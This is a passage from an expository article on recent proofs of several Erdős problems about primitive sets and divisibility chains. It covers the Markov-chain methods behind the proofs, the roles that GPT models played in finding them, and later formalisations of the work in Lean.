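A problem's reputation could also discourage people from trying simple ideas. Lichtman's mentors had advised him against working on #164, and Price knew nothing of the history of #1196. There is a parallel in language models. Barreto told Quanta Magazine (*Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*) that GPT-5.2 made little headway if he and Price said that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make a problem seem easier than it was. This is an anecdote about an older model, not a controlled test, and it is weak evidence about human mathematicians. Price's prompt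 for #1196 didn't say that the problem was open, but it warned that the proof might need new and creative ideas.

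## What the method has proved since and where it stops

Alexeev and colleagues proved five more theorems about primitive sets and divisibility chains by changing the chain's rule, its starting masses or the weight. Three of these theorems had been open conjectures. Przemek Chojecki and GPT-5.4 Pro then used the same method to solve another Erdős problem, #858.

| Result | Before 2026 | Chain | Who found the first proof by this method |
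|---|---|---|---|
| #164: the primes have the largest Erdős sum | proved in 2022 | von Mangoldt chain, altered to stop at primes | GPT-5.4 Pro and people together |
| 2 is "Erdős-strong" | open | von Mangoldt chain with a new weight | GPT-5.4 Pro helped |
| Banks–Martin conjecture for odd primes | open | removes one prime at a time, with extra weight on small primes | an early version of GPT-5.5 Pro helped |
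| #1217: long divisibility chains in dense sets | open | von Mangoldt chain, run upwards from 1 | GPT-5.4 Pro in an autonomous run |
| Ahlswede–Khachatrian–Sárközy inequality | proved in 2004 | multiplies by random powers of small primes | the paper mentions no AI contribution |
| #858: a weaker form of primitivity | open | sends each number to one particular divisor | Chojecki with several instances of GPT-5.4 Pro |

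### A short proof of #164

In 2022, Lichtman proved that no primitive set has a larger Erdős sum than the primes. He had to track the second-largest prime factor and treat the prime 2 separately. The new proof uses a downward chain that always stops at a prime.

The von Mangoldt chain nearly does this already. Each step removes a power of a single prime, so the chain can skip the primes and go straight to 1 only from a prime power. From 8, for example, it goes to 4, 2 or 1 with probability 1/3 each. Alexeev and colleagues redirect the move to 1 to the prime itself, so 8 now goes to 4 with probability 1/3 and to 2 with probability 2/3. In general, p^k goes to p with probability 2/k for k ≥ 2, and the primes become the absorbing states.

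The redirected moves bring extra mass to the primes, so one has to check that the Erdős weight is still sub-invariant, meaning that no number receives more than its own weight in one step. Write p = 2^z. Before the change, p received at most z/(z + 1/2) of its weight, which leaves at least 1/(2z + 1) to spare. The redirected moves add

1/(4p) + 1/(9p²) + 1/(16p³) + ...

of the weight of p, and this always fits into the spare room. The prime 2 received about 0.55 of its weight before the change and receives about 0.16 more after it.

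Now reverse the chain and start it with mass 1/(p log p) at each prime p. By the same induction as for the upward von Mangoldt chain, every composite number then has a hitting mass equal to its Erdős weight. So for every primitive set A of numbers greater than 1

f(A) ≤ the sum of 1/(p log p) over all primes p = 1.6366.

This argument has no error term, because the starting masses are exactly the terms of the sum over the primes. It also works with any smaller set Q of primes. If every prime factor of every member of A is in Q, then f(A) is at most the Erdős sum of Q.

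### Even numbers and odd numbers

The proof of #1196 gives a better bound for large odd numbers without any change to the chain. A chain that starts from an odd number can land only on odd numbers below x, whose reciprocals add up to about half of log x. A primitive set of large odd numbers therefore has an Erdős sum of at most 1/2 + O(1/log x). For large numbers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, the same argument gives a limit of 8/30, the share of all integers with this property.

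If a primitive set contains only even numbers, of any size, its Erdős sum is at most 1/(2 log 2), or about 0.721. This bound is exact because the set {2} attains it. It means that the prime 2 is Erdős-strong. A prime p is Erdős-strong if no primitive set whose members all have smallest prime factor p has a larger Erdős sum than {p}. Lichtman proved this property for all odd primes in 2022 but left 2 open. If every prime is Erdős-strong, #164 follows, because one can group the members of a primitive set by their smallest prime factor.

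To prove this, write each member as 2n. The numbers n also form a primitive set, and the Erdős weight of 2n is half of 1/(n log(2n)). Alexeev and colleagues keep the von Mangoldt chain and show that 1/(n log(2n)) is sub-invariant for it. In the integral, the bound log 2/(2^u − 1), which comes from the eta function, is multiplied by (1 − 2^(−u))/log 2, giving 2^(−u). Starting the reversed chain at 1 with mass 1/log 2 then gives the result. Together with Lichtman's result for odd primes, this gives another proof of #164.

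The Banks–Martin conjecture extends #164 from primes to numbers with exactly k prime factors. Let Q be a set of primes, and let A be a primitive set whose members have at least k prime factors, all from Q. The conjecture says that the Erdős sum f(A) is at most the Erdős sum of the numbers with exactly k prime factors, all from Q. The case k = 1 is the version of #164 for numbers whose prime factors all lie in Q.

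As Banks and Martin originally stated it, the conjecture is false, because they allowed Q to contain 2. The layer N_7, whose members all have at least six prime factors, has a larger sum than N_6. Alexeev and colleagues proved the conjecture for every set Q of odd primes. (Tao's blog post about the paper has "at most k" instead of "at least k". With that wording the theorem would be false, since the odd primes have at most two prime factors and a larger sum than the odd members of N_2.)

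The proof needs a chain that can't jump over a layer, so it removes one prime at a time. If p divides n exactly v times, the chain moves from n to n/p with probability proportional to

v × log p × p/(p − 2).

The last factor is 3 for p = 3 and 5/3 for p = 5, and it tends to 1 for large primes. From 45 = 3 × 3 × 5, the chain removes a 3 with probability 0.711, compared with 0.577 without this factor. For p = 2 the factor is infinite, so the construction fails in the same case as the conjecture.

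The odd-looking factor makes two estimates fit together. Let λ be the sum of v log p × p/(p − 2) over the primes that divide m. The mass arriving at m has two parts, one of which exists only because m may already contain the prime that the chain removes. As shares of m's weight, that part is at most

1/2 − log m/(2λ),

and the other part is at most 1/2 + log m/(2λ). For a power of 3, the two bounds are 1/3 and 2/3. They always add up to 1, so the Erdős weight is sub-invariant. The proof then starts the reversed chain on the layer for k, as the proof of #164 started it on the primes.

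The odd Banks–Martin theorem also implies #1196 in its original form. Large numbers with fewer than k odd prime factors have negligible total weight. We can group the remaining members of a primitive set by how many times 2 divides them. Those divisible by 2 exactly j times contribute at most 2^(−j) times the sum for odd numbers with exactly k prime factors. Adding over all j gives at most twice that sum. The sum tends to 1/2 as k grows, so the bound tends to 1.

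Another consequence is that, for any fixed set Q of odd primes, the sums of the layers built from Q never rise with k. Padhi proved that the sums strictly fall when Q contains all odd primes, and that they eventually fall when Q is a set of odd primes that omits only a thin set of primes. The proof uses generating functions and computer-certified numerical bounds instead of Markov chains. Padhi leaves open the general case where Q contains 2.

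### Long divisibility chains in dense sets

The applications so far use random chains to limit primitive sets. The solution to Problem #1217 uses a random chain to find a long divisibility chain inside a given set A.

The integers up to x have a total Erdős weight of about log log x. Let Δ be the upper limit, as x grows, of the share of this weight that belongs to A. Alexeev and colleagues prove that if Δ is positive, then A contains an infinite divisibility chain that, for every ε > 0, has at least (Δ − ε) log log x members up to x for infinitely many x. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi had conjectured this in 1966 under a stronger assumption about the density of A. In general, the order log log x can't be improved, because if A leaves out the rare integers n with far more than log log n prime factors, no chain in A can have many more than log log x members up to x.

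The three had expected the answer to follow from #1196, and part of it does. Suppose that all members of A are at least x and that the longest chain in A has h members. The members of A that no other member divides form a primitive set. Remove them, and repeat with what is left. After h rounds nothing remains, so A splits into at most h primitive sets, and

f(A) ≤ h × (1 + O(1/log x)).

A set with a large Erdős sum must therefore contain a long finite chain. But this gives a separate chain for each range of numbers, and Alexeev and colleagues saw no obvious way to join them into one infinite chain.

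A single upward run of the von Mangoldt chain from 1 covers all ranges at once. It hits each large n with a probability close to the Erdős weight of n, so on average it meets about Δ log log x members of A up to x, for suitable x. The proof also bounds the average of the square of the number of members met, because the first average could come from a few extremely long runs, different ones for different x. A run that passes through n has met at most as many smaller numbers as n has prime factors, which keeps that average at the order of (log log x)². So, with positive probability, a run meets A often enough for infinitely many x. The members of A on such a run form the required chain.

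GPT-5.4 Pro found a first proof of #1217 in an autonomous run, as it had for #1196. According to a comment on Bloom's page for #1196, the solution posted for #1217 used a variant of the zeta process that doesn't skip primes, though its hitting probabilities depend somewhat on how a number factorises.

### Sums of reciprocals

Two further results use the weight 1/n instead of 1/(n log n), and neither uses Λ to choose the steps.

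The first is the Ahlswede–Khachatrian–Sárközy inequality. If A is primitive and 3 ≤ x ≤ y, the reciprocals of the members of A between y/x and y add up to at most a fixed multiple of

log x / √(log log x).

The reciprocals of all the integers in this range add up to about log x. The case y = x is Behrend's theorem of 1935.

The new proof builds numbers upwards, starting from numbers with no prime factor below x and multiplying at each step by a random power of a prime up to x. The probability of choosing each power is roughly proportional to its reciprocal. If n has k different small prime factors, the chain can reach n by adding them in any of k! orders, as in Lubell's proof of Sperner's theorem. The hitting mass of n is at least a quantity inversely proportional to the probability that a Poisson variable with mean about log log x equals k. That probability is at most about 1/√(2π log log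 x), so every n in the range receives enough mass.

Problem #858 weakens the condition on A. A set of integers up to N may contain both a and a multiple a·t, unless every prime factor of t is larger than a. For example, 6 and 12 can belong to the same set, but 2 and 6 can't. The problem asks how large the sum of 1/n over such a set can be, as a share of log N. Taking all the integers above √N easily gives one half. This set is allowed because if a is above √N and every prime factor of t is larger than a, then a·t is larger than N. In *Erdős Problem #858*, Bloom gives the answer as a constant of about 0.618 and credits it to Chojecki and GPT-5.4 Pro.

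The proof can be written as a flow network in which each n sends its whole weight, 1/n, to a single smaller number, the largest divisor m for which every prime factor of n/m is larger than m. For example, 42 sends its weight to 6, 6 to 2, and 2 to 1. A permitted set can't contain two numbers on the same path.

The size of the best set depends on where inflow and outflow balance. For n = N^u with u below 1/2, the primes alone supply an inflow of about log((1 − u)/u) times the outflow. This would put the balance at u = 1/(1 + e), or about 0.269, but products of two primes add a little more inflow and move it to 0.2804. The best set therefore consists essentially of the numbers above N^0.2804 whose weight flows directly below this threshold. The sum of their reciprocals is about 0.6188 log N.

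Chojecki wrote on the problem's page that it was the "cleanest application" of the ideas from #1196, but that one prompt had not been enough. The first version came from a long exchange with several instances of GPT-5.4 Pro, and a shorter argument for the asymptotic result followed.

### Proofs checked in Lean

The first two formalisations in Lean covered different parts of the work:

- Math Inc.'s agent Gauss formalised a version of the von Mangoldt proof of #1196, in roughly 4,000 lines.
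- Alexeev used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to formalise the theorem that 2 is Erdős-strong and two proofs of #164. One follows the argument that stops the chain at primes, and the other goes through Erdős-strong primes. The code uses flow networks instead of Markov chains.

A third project added #1217 in June 2026. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several AI agents divide a paper into small lemmas, prove them in parallel and repair statements that turn out to be wrong. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 without internet access. They received the source of the paper by Alexeev and colleagues and the theorems to formalise.

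| Run | Lines of Lean | Rounds | Cost at API prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1196 | 3,988 | 17 | $189 |
| #164 and #1217, building on the first run | 14,592, including reused code | 40 | $624 |

Both runs finished without using "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Nobody had formalised #1217 before. Together, these projects cover all of the paper's six main theorems except the odd Banks–Martin theorem and the Ahlswede–Khachatrian–Sárközy inequality.

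A Lean proof establishes exactly the statement entered, which may differ from the intended one. Zhang and colleagues ran into this with #1196. Lean's mathematical library gives an infinite sum the value 0 if it doesn't converge, so the first version of the bound would have been true even for a divergent sum. The agents noticed this and added the condition that the sum converges. This loses nothing mathematically, because the bound for finite subsets already forces the sum to converge. A similar convention made the first formal statement of #1217 wrong, so the agents rewrote it with numbers that can be infinite.

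The checking also showed which steps were hard to replace. Lean's automatic tools couldn't prove that the eta function increases, and an apparently simpler route led to a false inequality. The agents then went back to the paper's argument with gamma variables.

According to the discussion on Bloom's page, an AI system called Aristotle formalised the streamlined proof for #858, except for Mertens' theorem and an analytic result. A commenter objected that the analytic result contained two claims that still needed proofs.

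### The size of the error term

Sothanaphan's version of the proof, found with GPT, gives the sharpest bound so far for primitive sets whose members are all at least x:

f(A) ≤ 1 + γ/log x + O(1/log² x),

where γ is 0.577. This is probably far from the truth. For x = 2^20, about a million, γ/log x is 0.042. The layer N_20 consists entirely of numbers at least this large, and its sum is below 1 by only 0.0000145. Doubling x roughly halves the shortfall of the corresponding layer, while halving γ/log x requires squaring x.

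The layers don't even show that the best possible bound has to exceed 1 for large x. Alexeev and colleagues think it natural to conjecture a much smaller error term, but warn that proving it might depend on the Riemann hypothesis or other unproved statements.

They also suspect that the von Mangoldt chain is the wrong tool for this, because it can jump over primitive sets. Near x, the average chance of a jump is of the same order as the current error term. Tao had hoped the one-prime process, which never jumps over a layer, would give an error that shrinks faster than 1/log x.

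Sawin pointed out that a weight that depends on how n factorises will usually give a worse bound than one that depends only on the size of n, because the lowest ratio of hitting mass to Erdős weight determines the bound. He suggested a process that chooses each distinct prime factor p of n with probability proportional to log p. This process might behave more smoothly, but he expected its invariant weight to have no neat formula.

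### Problems beyond the present method

The method also hasn't yielded the sharp form of Behrend's theorem. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi showed in 1967 that the best constant in front of log x/√(log log x) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The random-chain proof gives the right order of growth, but Alexeev and colleagues couldn't recover this constant. It appears in their argument as the height of the Poisson peak, but they estimate the starting mass only up to an unspecified constant factor, so the exact value is lost. Chain/antichain duality implies that better distributions of mass exist.

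Problem #143 is harder to fit into the method. It replaces whole numbers with real numbers that are at least 2 and asks for a set A in which no multiple of one member comes within a distance of 1 of another:

|qx − y| ≥ 1 for all different x and y in A and every positive whole number q.

When A consists of whole numbers, this condition just means that A is primitive. The question is whether the sum of 1/(x log x) over A must still be finite.

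Random chains don't carry over because approximate divisibility isn't transitive. Twice 10 is within 1 of 20.9, and five times 20.9 is exactly 104.5, but the nearest multiple of 10 to 104.5 is 100, which is 4.5 away. The set {10, 104.5} therefore satisfies the condition, even though a downward chain could go from 104.5 to 20.9 to 10 and meet the set twice. The hitting probabilities could then add up to more than 1.

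Alexeev and colleagues list #143 as open and see no ordering of the real numbers that could replace divisibility. Dimitris Koukoulopoulos, Youness Lamzouri and Lichtman had already proved a weaker statement by a different method that uses graphs built from greatest common divisors. They showed that the sum of 1/x over the members of A up to N becomes negligible compared with log N.
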